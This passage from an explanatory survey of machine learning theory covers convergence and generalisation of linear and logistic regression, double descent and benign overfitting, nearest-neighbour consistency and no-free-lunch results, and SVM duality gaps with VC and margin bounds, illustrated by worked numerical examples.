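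The rate can hold even if the linear model is wrong. Under regularity conditions on the inputs, the excess error over the *best linear* predictor is still about σ²d/n when d is small compared with n, with σ² now including the misfit. The formula does not measure how bad the best linear predictor is, which is a matter of approximation error.

### More features than examples

The solution is not unique when some curvature is zero. This happens when one feature is a linear combination of others, as with age, year of birth and a constant column in records from the same year. It always happens when d exceeds n, because H has at most n positive curvatures, so the loss is constant along at least d − n directions.

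With a single training example, whose input is (1, 2) and label is 5, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). The starting weights determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. Each update adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so training from (0, 0) stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). Training from (3, 0) stops at (3.4, 0.8).

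*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the same argument for the general case. If gradient descent starts from zero, the weights always remain a linear combination of the inputs. Only one minimiser has that form. Any other differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every input, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is longer. Gradient descent from zero therefore converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Lipton's claim that the solution is unique holds here only if the algorithm and starting point are specified along with the loss.

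Adding a penalty (μ/2)·|w|² to the training error, a method called ridge regression, restores a unique minimum, because it raises every curvature by μ.

### The error peak and the second descent

The last row of the house-price table already showed the error rising sharply as n approached d. Hastie and colleagues calculated what happens on both sides of that point, in the limit where d and n grow together and their ratio γ = d/n stays fixed. For features that are independent of each other and have variance 1, with true weights of squared length r², the excess error of the shortest solution approaches

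σ²·γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²·(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the excess is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Past the peak it falls to 10.5 at γ = 1.1 and 3.5 at 1.8, then rises slowly towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. This fall after the peak is the second half of *double descent*.

The peak comes from directions in which the bowl is almost flat. Noise in the labels shifts the solution along each axis by an amount with variance σ²/(nλ), so the shift can be very large where the curvature λ is tiny. Near d = n some curvatures are almost zero, yet the model still has to pass through every noisy label. With many more features, the shortest solution can spread the same fit over more weights, each of them smaller, so the noise adds less error. However, the weights lie in the n-dimensional space that the inputs span, and the r² term is the error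 from missing the part of β outside that space.

In this example the error in the second descent never falls below 3.4, while using a tenth as many features as examples would give an error of 0.11. Having more features than examples is better only in other settings. Hastie and colleagues analyse one where each feature depends on a few hidden variables plus noise, and the error can keep falling as features are added without limit. They also show that when the features are independent, a well-tuned ridge penalty gives a lower error than the shortest solution at every γ. The peak is thus largely a result of fitting noisy labels exactly, and a practitioner can avoid it.

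### When fitting the noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the shortest solution can match every noisy label and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on the variances of the inputs along their different axes, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the curvatures the bowl would have with unlimited data. Leaving out the k largest, they define two measures of how many directions remain:

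r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ²

with each sum over i > k. Both equal the plain number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²·(k\*/n + n/R_k\*)

to the expected error. A further condition, that r₀ be small compared with n, keeps the shortest solution from losing the true signal.

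With 1,000 examples whose inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and a million weak ones with variance 0.00001, k\* is 10 and R_k\* is a million, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.001. The strong directions behave like an ordinary regression with 10 features. The model fits the noise almost entirely through the weak directions, which hardly affect any prediction. If the same total variance were spread over only 2,000 weak directions, the second term alone would be 0.5, and the noise would make predictions much less accurate.

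With infinitely many directions and variances of the form 1/(kᵅ·lnᵝ(k+1)), overfitting is harmless only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, found that harmless overfitting generally does not occur if the linear model is incorrect. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other definitions of "shortest", such as the smallest sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is harmless can depend on whether the inputs follow a bell curve.

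Nobody observes the true variances, so a bound computed from the trained model would be a useful replacement for these conditions. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that, within a broad class of such bounds, any bound that is valid for enough distributions must be too large by a fixed amount on some quite ordinary distribution.

### Logistic regression on separable data

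Logistic regression uses the same linear score w·x but a different loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))) for labels y of +1 and −1. The loss is convex, and like the squared loss it has one finite minimum, provided that no linear boundary separates the classes and the inputs vary in every direction.

If a boundary does separate the classes, the loss has no minimum. Let u be a set of weights that separates them. Moving the weights in the direction of u raises the score for the right label on every example, which always lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero. Training pushes the loss towards zero by increasing the length of the weight vector without limit.

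The direction of the weights still converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps, with a suitably small step size,

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + a remainder

where ŵ points in the direction of the separator with the widest margin and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. Once the scores are large, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score. Only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and the weights become a combination of those. Logistic regression thus settles the choice that the perceptron left to the order of the examples, though it takes its time. The loss falls as 1/t but the error in the direction only as 1/ln t, so halving that error means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million.

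The direction is enough for a bank that wants only labels, but not for one that wants probabilities. On the examples nearest the boundary, the predicted probability of the wrong label falls roughly as 1/t, so the model's confidence depends on how long it was trained. A ridge penalty fixes this too by restoring a finite minimum.

### Steps beyond the classical limit

The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds a quarter of the curvature of linear regression on the same inputs, so any step size below 8/λ_max is safe, with λ_max computed from H as before. On separable data, much larger steps also work. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the number of steps T is fixed in advance, a step size proportional to T can bring the final loss down to order 1/T² (up to logarithms) instead of 1/T, although the loss jumps up and down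 at first.

Their proof allowed the length of the unstable phase to grow in proportion to the step size. For data with two features, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) bounds that length independently of the step size. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproves the conjecture that such a bound holds for any number of features. In the worst case, for small margins, the length grows as a power of ln η, with exponent min(n, d) − 2. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) shows that a loss of ε can be reached in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε).

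In *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, Musat and Boumal (2026) prove that for a given separable dataset, at most 4n/γ² + 1 steps reach any target loss if the step size η is large enough. This is compatible with the worst-case result of Wen and colleagues, who fix the step size and then look for the hardest dataset, because Musat and Boumal choose the step size after fixing the dataset. In their proof, as η grows, the weights divided by η come to follow a perceptron that corrects all its mistakes at once, and Novikoff's argument limits the number of steps in which it can still make corrections. Once the weights separate the data perfectly, a larger η lowers the loss by making them longer, so a tiny loss obtained this way is no evidence of a wide margin.

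Oscillation isn't necessary for fast convergence, either. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) gets an exponential rate from a simple schedule of increasing step sizes that avoids the unstable phase.

On inseparable data, large steps can prevent logistic regression from converging. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies steps below 2/λ, where λ is the curvature at the minimum. With these steps, training converges if it starts close enough to the minimum, but may cycle forever if it starts elsewhere. One of the paper's datasets has a single feature, with 250 examples at 1, 200 at −1 and 15 outliers at 70, all labelled +1. With a step of 1.5/λ, or about 6.3, the weight can enter a loop that repeats every seven steps. While the weight is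 positive, the model classifies the outliers with near certainty, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. When a step overshoots and makes the weight negative, the outliers contribute a huge gradient that moves the weight back to where the loop began.

Those 15 outliers hardly change the minimum or the curvature there, but they cut the classical safe step from 8 to about 0.05. Meng and colleagues prove that steps up to 1/λ always converge when the data have a single feature. With two or more features, they can construct a cycle for a step size equal to any fraction of 2/λ, however small. Making all examples equally long removes the outliers. A follow-up, *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025), finds that this rules out cycles with one feature but not in general. Datasets that produce cycles may be rare in practice. The 2024 experiments found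 no clear cycle below 2/λ on two real datasets. But λ is unknown until training has found the minimum, so only the smaller classical limit can be used to choose a step beforehand.

### Retraining with nobody watching

Lipton's cautious confidence in automatic retraining is reasonable for linear regression, as long as the system recomputes the step size each time it retrains. Suppose the step size is 1, the curvature along the price column is 1, and a supplier starts sending prices in pence instead of pounds. The curvature becomes 10,000, and each step multiplies the error in that direction by −9,999. A script that sets the step size from the new inputs will converge, though slowly.

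The script can also check for flat directions. If a shop stops selling a product, that product's column may be all zeros, and the data then don't determine its weight. Training from zero leaves the weight at zero, but training that continues from yesterday's weights keeps yesterday's value. In logistic regression, tonight's data may also be separable even if last night's were not, in which case the weights will never converge without a penalty.

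A unique solution may still change a great deal from one night to the next. In the house-price example with 1,000 sales, the standard error of a weight is about 0.6 along an axis with curvature 1 and about 6.3 along an axis with curvature 0.01. Two independent samples from the same market could give visibly different weights but nearly the same predictions.

The convergence proof also doesn't show whether the labels are correct. Labels don't appear in H, so a regression on accidentally shuffled labels converges at the same rate to its own unique solution. The d/n formula doesn't cover that case either, so the script still needs a test on examples whose labels someone has checked.

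## Nearest neighbours: an error bound without a rate

The nearest-neighbour rule keeps its training data, whereas the perceptron and linear regression reduce theirs to a set of weights. It gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. A variant, k-nearest neighbours, takes a majority vote among the k closest examples. The rule has no weights to train, so nothing has to converge, and the same data always give the same predictions, apart from ties. The computation happens at prediction time, when a naive search compares the new input with every stored example. Barredo Arrieta's survey lists nearest neighbours among the models that can count as transparent.

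Training error is useless for judging the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour. The rule therefore labels every training example correctly, even if the labels are random, unless two examples have the same input but different labels. Guarantees for the rule instead compare its true error with the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

### The Bayes error

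Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The best prediction is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of this probability over all inputs is the *Bayes error*, B. It is the error of f\*, the best predictor of any kind in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition.

*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) gives the example of using weekly hours of study to predict whether a student will pass a course. Suppose a student who studies x hours passes with probability x/(5 + x). The best classifier predicts a pass for anyone who studies more than five hours. Its error probability B is about 0.306 if hours are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and 0.5 if every student studies exactly five hours. Recording the students' health or ability as well might lower B, so B depends on the choice of inputs as well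 as on the unknown distribution.

### The Cover and Hart bound

Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that, with two classes and unlimited data, the error of the one-neighbour rule is at most 2B(1 − B), where B is the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

As the data grow, the nearest stored example x′ gets ever closer to the new input x, so η(x′) gets close to η(x). The two labels are independent draws with almost the same probabilities. The rule makes a mistake when they differ, which happens with probability

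η(x)·(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))·η(x′) → 2η(x)(1 − η(x))

If m is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), the limit is 2m − 2m². The average of m is B, and the average of m² is at least B², so the average error is at most 2B − 2B². For B = 0.05, this bound is 0.095.

How close the rule's error comes to this bound depends on how the noise is spread across inputs. If every input has a 5% chance of carrying the less likely label, the error is 0.095. If instead a tenth of the inputs have coin-flip labels and the rest have no noise, B is still 0.05, but the rule's error is also 0.05, because copying a label is as good as any other guess when the label is a coin flip. In the student example, the limit is 0.405 and the bound is 0.425.

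Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summed up the result by saying that the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. The bound also implies that if the one-neighbour error levels off at 9.5%, no classifier using the same inputs can have an error below 5%, although it is difficult to know that the error has levelled off.

Using more neighbours reduces the limiting error. For a fixed odd k, Devroye and colleagues show that the limit is at most B(1 + √(2/k)). With 5% noise everywhere, using three neighbours instead of one lowers the limit from 0.095 to about 0.057, and with 201 neighbours it cannot exceed 0.055.

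### Universal consistency

A fixed k leaves a gap above B for most distributions. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, showed that the expected error approaches B for every distribution of inputs and labels if k grows without limit as n grows, but k/n shrinks to zero. Statisticians call this property *universal consistency*. Setting k = √n meets both conditions, and the rule then uses 100 neighbours out of 10,000 examples and 1,000 out of a million.

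In effect, the rule estimates η(x) by the share of the k neighbours with label 1, and predicts 1 if the share exceeds one half. The excess error over B is at most twice the average error in this estimate. A larger k reduces the sampling noise, whose standard deviation is at most 1/(2√k), or 0.05 for 100 neighbours. A smaller k/n keeps the neighbours close to x, so their label probabilities resemble η(x).

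But η may be highly discontinuous, and then nearby inputs can have very different values of η. Stone's proof uses the fact that a continuous function can approximate any η except on a set of inputs with small probability. Those inputs could still cause large errors if they were neighbours of almost every other input. Stone ruled this out with a geometric lemma, which states that in d dimensions an example can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most Ck others, where the constant C depends only on d. *Universal Consistency of the k-NN Rule in Metric Spaces and Nagata Dimension* (Collins, Kumari and Pestov, 2020) gives a similar proof for other notions of distance that meet a suitable condition on dimension.

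Unlike a linear classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule has no fixed hypothesis class, and its approximation error disappears in the limit. However, Stone's theorem gives little help in choosing k for a particular dataset, because it allows k to grow like n^0.01 or n^0.99. For a million examples, that means one neighbour or about 870,000. In practice, people can choose k by counting errors on a separate set of examples. Devroye and colleagues show that this is also universally consistent if both the training set and the separate set keep growing and the separate set is not too small.

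### No rate for every distribution

Stone's theorem also doesn't specify how many examples bring the error within, say, 1% of B. No theorem can do so for all distributions, whichever learner one uses. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, in the form that Devroye and colleagues give, is this:

For every learner, every number of examples n and every ε > 0, there is a distribution with zero Bayes error on which the learner's expected error is at least ½ − ε.

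To prove it, take K equally likely inputs and choose a label for each by flipping a coin. Once chosen, the labels are fixed, so a perfect classifier exists. The learner sees n examples. A new input differs from all of them with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, and in that case the training data contain no information about its label, so the learner is wrong half the time. Averaged over all the ways the coins could fall, the error is at least

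½ · (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

At least one labelling must have an error at least as high as the average. With 10,000 examples and a million inputs, that average is 0.495, and it approaches ½ as the number of inputs, K, grows.

The theorem is compatible with the error bounds in the first section because it rules out only a guarantee, given before anyone sees the data, that the error will be close to the Bayes error. In the bad case, a held-out test would correctly measure an error near 50%, and even the best model in a finite class may be wrong half the time.

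The bad distribution here depends on n, but *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* (Devroye, 1982) covers fixed distributions too. For any learner and any sequence a₁, a₂, … that falls to zero, however slowly, there is one fixed distribution on which the learner's error exceeds B + aₙ for infinitely many n. So no learner can guarantee an error within c/n of B on every distribution once n is large enough, even if c may depend on the distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress this difference between a single bad distribution and one that changes with n.

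The 1996 book has a stronger version, in which B = 0 and the error is at least aₙ at every n. It requires that the sequence never rises and starts no higher than 1/16. Suppose aₙ starts at 1/16 and halves each time the data grow a millionfold. Some distribution then keeps the learner's error above 1.5% even after a trillion examples, although a perfect classifier exists. The proof again assigns labels by coin flips, this time to an infinite list of inputs. Their probabilities fall so slowly that the unseen inputs always have a total probability of at least 8aₙ. The chance that the error falls below 2aₙ under a random labelling is at most e⁻²ⁿ. These chances add up to about 0.16 over all n, so some labelling keeps the error at or above aₙ at every sample size.

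### Smoothness and the curse of dimensionality

A rate therefore requires an assumption about how the labels depend on the inputs. Assuming only that η is smooth isn't enough, since Devroye and colleagues note that the slow-rate theorem holds even if η is infinitely differentiable. Such a function can still be as steep as the proof requires.

Suppose instead that the inputs lie in a bounded region and that η changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance. In d dimensions, the k nearest of n examples lie at a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d). The estimate of η(x) is then off by at most about L·(k/n)^(1/d) because the neighbours are elsewhere, and by about 1/√k because there are only k of them. The two errors are of the same order when k is proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), and the excess error is then at most of order

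n^(−1/(d+2))

Halving this bound takes 2^(d+2) times as much data:

| Number of features | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times |
| 2 | 16 times |
| 5 | 128 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times |
| 20 | about 4.2 million times |

This is the *curse of dimensionality*. If a million examples are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube, a smaller cube must span half the range of every feature to contain one example on average, so even the nearest neighbour is far away.

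Real data are often easier to learn from. If all 20 features are smooth functions of two underlying quantities, the examples lie on a two-dimensional surface, and neighbours get closer as quickly as they would with two features. But this is another assumption about an unknown distribution. Devroye and colleagues doubt the practical value of such conditions, because one cannot determine from any amount of training data whether η is, for instance, twice differentiable.

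### Three speeds of learning

Another kind of assumption is that the right answer belongs to a known hypothesis class, so that models in the class get arbitrarily close to zero error. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved that, apart from trivial classes, the expected error on each fixed distribution can then fall in only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

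The phrase "on each fixed distribution" matters. Take a class of two classifiers that disagree on a share ε of the inputs. The learner can pick the wrong one only if no training example falls among those inputs, so its expected error is at most

ε · (1 − ε)ⁿ

For any fixed ε, this falls exponentially with n. But for each n the worst ε is about 1/n, which gives roughly 0.37/n. A bound that covers all distributions can therefore shrink no faster than 1/n, although every individual learning curve falls much faster. Classical PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory studies this worst case. Bousquet and colleagues argue that it is too pessimistic, because a practitioner who trains on more and more data from one source sees a single curve.

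| Hypothesis class | Best possible speed |
|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers, on whole-number inputs | exponential |
| Thresholds anywhere on the real line | 1/n |
| All classifiers | arbitrarily slow |

A game determines which speed applies. An opponent names an input, waits for the learner's prediction and declares it wrong, as long as some model in the class fits all the labels so far. With whole-number thresholds, where the label is 1 from the threshold upwards, the learner can predict 0 until its first mistake. Only finitely many thresholds then remain, so the learner can limit itself to finitely many more mistakes. On the real line, the opponent can go on forever by always naming the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold. The exponential speed is possible exactly when the opponent cannot go on forever. The arbitrarily slow case arises when the opponent can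 go on forever even in a version that is harder for it, where it names one input, then two, then three and so on, and every pattern of labels must still be possible for each group.

Some classes can be learned at an exponential speed, but a learner that fits the training data perfectly can still be arbitrarily slow on them. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three speeds to any fixed number of labels.

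The exponential speed is of limited use to someone who wants a guarantee before training, because it depends on ε, which is unknown. In the example with two classifiers, the error is negligible after 1,000 examples if ε = 0.01, but if ε = 0.0001, those examples would probably include none on which the classifiers disagree. The theorem therefore can't be used to decide when to stop collecting data.

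### A learning problem that the axioms cannot settle

In most of these results, mathematicians can at least prove whether a class is learnable. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) presents a problem where they cannot prove this either way from ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics. The paper drew wide attention in 2019, when a version appeared in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

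Ben-David and colleagues studied a problem in which an unknown distribution produces points between 0 and 1, and only countably many points have positive probability. After seeing a sample, the learner must output a finite set of points that captures nearly all the probability. They showed that this is possible exactly when two players, Alice and Bob, can win a certain game. Alice receives a finite set S and sends Bob at most k of its points, where k is fixed. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains S.

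If the points are whole numbers, Alice needs to send only the largest, and Bob replies with every number up to it. If they are numbers between 0 and 1, how many she must send depends on the size of the infinite set of all such numbers. The *continuum hypothesis* states that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than this interval. If it is true, one can order the interval so that each point has only countably many predecessors. Alice sends the last point of S in this order. The points up to and including that one can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so she also sends the point of S with the highest number, and Bob replies with every point up to that number. Two points are then enough, and with 199 examples the learner would miss at most 1% of the probability on average.

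In general, k points suffice exactly when the interval is smaller than the infinite size called ℵₖ. The problem is therefore learnable only if the interval is smaller than one of ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen's work on the continuum hypothesis implies that, if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that the interval is smaller than one of these sizes.

Ben-David and colleagues concede that the problem may never arise in practice. On a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits, the interval has finitely many points, and Bob could return them all. The learners in their theorem are also arbitrary mathematical functions that need not be programmable. The mathematician K. P. Hart therefore objected, in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019), that the problem is not really undecidable, because no algorithm solves it.

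Later results come closer to ordinary classification. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs hypothesis classes for which deciding learnability is equivalent to deciding whether a given program halts. No algorithm can do that for every program, so no algorithm can decide from a class's description, for every class, whether it is learnable. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) describes a very simple class for which ZFC can prove that a randomised learner exists but cannot settle whether a deterministic one does.

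## Support vector machines and decision trees: provable training and readable predictions

The perceptron stops at the first separator it reaches, and the nearest-neighbour rule has no weights to train. A support vector machine (SVM) has a training problem with exactly one best setting of the weights, and the user can measure during training how far the current weights are from it. However, the finished model can be almost impossible to read. A small decision tree classifies an input using a few yes-or-no questions, so anyone can follow its predictions, but finding the best tree is computationally hard.

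### The training problem of a support vector machine

When a boundary separates the classes, an SVM looks for the one with the widest margin. The usual formulation demands y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example and then makes w as short as possible. The margin is 1/|w|, so the shortest weights give the widest one. Real data are seldom separable, so the *soft-margin* version lets examples fall short of 1 at a price c per unit:

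P(w) = ½|w|² + c · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ))

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, write the shortfalls as separate variables, which gives an equivalent problem, and note that it is convex. The term ½|w|² has a bowl-shaped graph. The graph of each shortfall is flat at zero on one side and a straight slope on the other, so it bends only upwards. Adding such functions cannot create a second valley.

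The bowl also makes the best weights unique. Suppose two different settings, w₁ and w₂, shared the lowest value of P. At their midpoint, the total penalty for shortfalls would be at most the average of its values at w₁ and w₂, while ½|w|² would be lower than its average by |w₁ − w₂|²/8. P would then be lower at the midpoint than at w₁ or w₂, which is a contradiction.

When trained on the three examples from the perceptron section, an SVM with c of at least 2.5 ends at (1, −1.5) regardless of the order of the examples. It therefore always labels the input (5, 2), on which the two perceptrons disagreed, as +1.

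The best bias may not be unique if the formula doesn't penalise it. Take one input at 1 with label +1, another at −1 with label −1, and c = 0.1. The best weight is 0.2, but every bias from −0.8 to 0.8 gives the same value of P. The model labels both inputs −1 when the bias is −0.8 and both +1 when it is 0.8. Penalising the bias like any other weight makes the solution unique.

### The duality gap

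The minimum of P is unknown during training, so the current value of P alone isn't enough to decide whether to stop. That decision also requires a lower bound on the minimum, which follows from a short argument.

Pick any number αᵢ between 0 and c for each example. The price of a shortfall, c·max(0, s), is never less than αᵢ·s, whether s is positive or negative. Therefore

P(w) ≥ ½|w|² + Σ αᵢ(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ))

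The right-hand side is a plain bowl in w. Its lowest point is at v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and its value there is

D(α) = Σ αᵢ − ½|v|²

So D(α) ≤ P(w) for every permitted α and every w. Minimising P is the *primal* problem and maximising D is the *dual*. For SVMs the two optimal values are equal. The difference P(w) − D(α) is the *duality gap*, and anyone can compute it from the training data. If the gap is 0.01, then P(w) is at most 0.01 above the minimum.

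With c = 10 in the three-example problem, P is 2.5 at the perceptron's weights (1, −2). Setting α to 2.4, 0.74 and 0 gives D ≈ 1.62, so P is at most 0.88 above its minimum at those weights. The true excess is 0.875. At the weights (1, −1.5), with α at 2.5, 0.75 and 0, P and D both equal 1.625, so further training cannot lower P.

The gap also limits the distance to the best weights w\*, because P curves upwards at least as sharply as ½|w|²:

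|w − w\*| ≤ √(2 · gap)

If no input is longer than 1 and the gap is 0.0002, every input's current score is within 0.02 of its final score, so any input that now scores above 0.02 or below −0.02 already has its final label.

For linear regression, the user could calculate the speed of convergence before training. The duality gap is available only during the run but, rounding aside, it is valid however the program found w and α, even if the optimiser has a bug. In this respect it is much like the small verified checker that Murphy and colleagues used for the perceptron.

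### VC dimension and PAC learning

The duality gap bounds only the optimisation error. To bound the estimation error, we need a result like the finite-class bound in the first section, which is an example of *uniform convergence*. This means that, with high probability, training error and true error are close for every classifier in the class at once. The finite-class bound doesn't apply directly to an SVM, because an SVM chooses from infinitely many weight vectors.

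Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of classifiers. For example, the rule "label 1 if the value is at most t" gives infinitely many classifiers, one for each threshold t, but on 1,000 different values they produce only 1,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings.

A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points but never four. For example, they cannot produce the XOR labelling. Linear classifiers with m features and a bias have VC dimension m + 1. A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways once n reaches d, so the number of labellings grows no faster than a power of n, instead of doubling with every point.

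The VC dimension also determines whether a class is *PAC learnable*, a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learner such that, for any ε and δ, a fixed number of i.i.d. examples brings its error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever rule in the class produced the labels. With two labels, and leaving aside technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The best learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, according to the summary of known results in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020).

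### A VC bound with numbers

Take linear classifiers with nine features and a bias, so that d = 10, and n = 100,000 examples. The standard bound combines Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality of 1971 with the limit on the number of labellings:

P(some classifier's gap exceeds ε) ≤ 4 · (2en/d)^d · exp(−nε²/8)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives

ε = √((8/n) · (d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/0.05))) ≈ 0.095

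A classifier that gets 5% of its training examples wrong could therefore have a true error of up to 14.5%. A held-out test of the same size would have a margin of 0.4 percentage points. The VC margin is 26 percentage points with 100 dimensions and 71 with 1,000, and the latter is too large to be informative.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof, which adds up the probabilities of bad events as though they never overlapped. This introduces the logarithm and part of the constant. The √(d/n) rate from the first section gives 0.01 here, before multiplying by a constant. No bound can improve on that order for the worst distribution, but most distributions are easier. The bound also has to hold for every classifier in the class, including many that no sensible learner would choose, and this requirement makes such bounds useless for some deep networks.

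A bound for the SVM itself can be far smaller. On separable data, at most d of the training examples determine the trained SVM, much as the examples that triggered corrections determine the perceptron. Bousquet and colleagues turn this fact into an error bound:

1. Cut the 100,000 examples into 20 blocks of 5,000. The ten examples that matter lie in at most ten of the blocks.
2. Training on those ten blocks alone would give the same classifier. The other 50,000 examples then act as a test set, and the classifier labels all of them correctly.
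3. Nobody knows beforehand which ten blocks these will be, so the proof allows for all 184,756 ways of choosing them, which is fewer than 4¹⁰.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

true error < 2/(n − 2d) · (d·ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.034%. Much of the improvement on 9.5 percentage points comes from assuming separable data, since the standard VC bound for any classifier without training errors is 0.33%. The remaining factor of ten comes from analysing the SVM instead of the whole class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved a version for the average error by 1966, but the high-probability version remained open from their 1974 book until this proof.

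### Kernels and the margin

The dual problem uses the inputs only through their dot products, xᵢ·xⱼ. We can therefore replace each dot product with a *kernel*, a function k(xᵢ, xⱼ) that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features but can be computed without writing out those lists. For two input features, the kernel (x·z)² corresponds to the list (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). If the inputs of XOR are coded as −1 and 1, its label is −x₁x₂, which is a multiple of the third feature, so a linear classifier on the new features solves it.

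The Gaussian kernel, which decays with the distance between two inputs, corresponds to infinitely many features. A classifier that uses it can shatter any finite set of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite and the VC bound gives no guarantee.

Requiring a margin restores one. Suppose the inputs have length at most R in the space of new features, and a set of m points is so easy to label that every labelling has a separator with margin γ. Show the points to a perceptron one at a time and always declare its prediction wrong. It makes m mistakes, yet some separator with margin γ fits all the declared labels, so Novikoff's theorem gives

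m ≤ (R/γ)²

The quantity (R/γ)² thus takes over the role of the dimension, however many features there are.

*Rademacher complexity* turns this idea into an error bound. It measures how well a class can match random noise. To compute it, one gives each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, finds the classifier whose scores correlate best with the signs, and averages that correlation over all choices of signs. For weights of length at most 1, the best correlation is the length of the vector (1/n)·Σ σᵢxᵢ, where σᵢ are the signs. The square of this length averages to at most R²/n because the cross terms cancel, so the complexity is at most R/√n.

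To get from scores to mistakes, the proof replaces the count of mistakes by a ramp that falls from 1 at the boundary to 0 at margin γ. The slope of the ramp is 1/γ, and the complexity grows by at most that factor. For a γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

This form of the bound goes back to Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson in 2002. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the last two terms add up to 0.067. That is less than the VC margin for ten dimensions, even though this bound holds in infinitely many dimensions.

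Memorisation still shows up in the bound. With a very narrow Gaussian kernel, any two training inputs count as almost completely dissimilar, and the SVM can fit even random labels. But the margin is then about 1/√n, so the term 2R/(γ√n) is about 2, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. As with the perceptron, nobody knows before training what margin the data will allow.

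### How close the margin bounds are to optimal

Researchers have spent two decades removing logarithms from the error bounds for classifiers that have margin γ on every training example. The last column below uses R/γ = 10 and 100,000 examples. It omits the unspecified constants and the confidence-level terms, so its entries are useful only for comparing the bounds.

| Result | Applies to | Main term | Value |
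|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | every such classifier | (R/γ)²·ln²n / n | 0.13 |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | every such classifier | (R/γ)²·ln n / n | 0.012 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | every such classifier | (R/γ)²·ln(eγ²n/R²) / n | 0.008 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020 | the SVM's own output | (R/γ)² / n | 0.001 |

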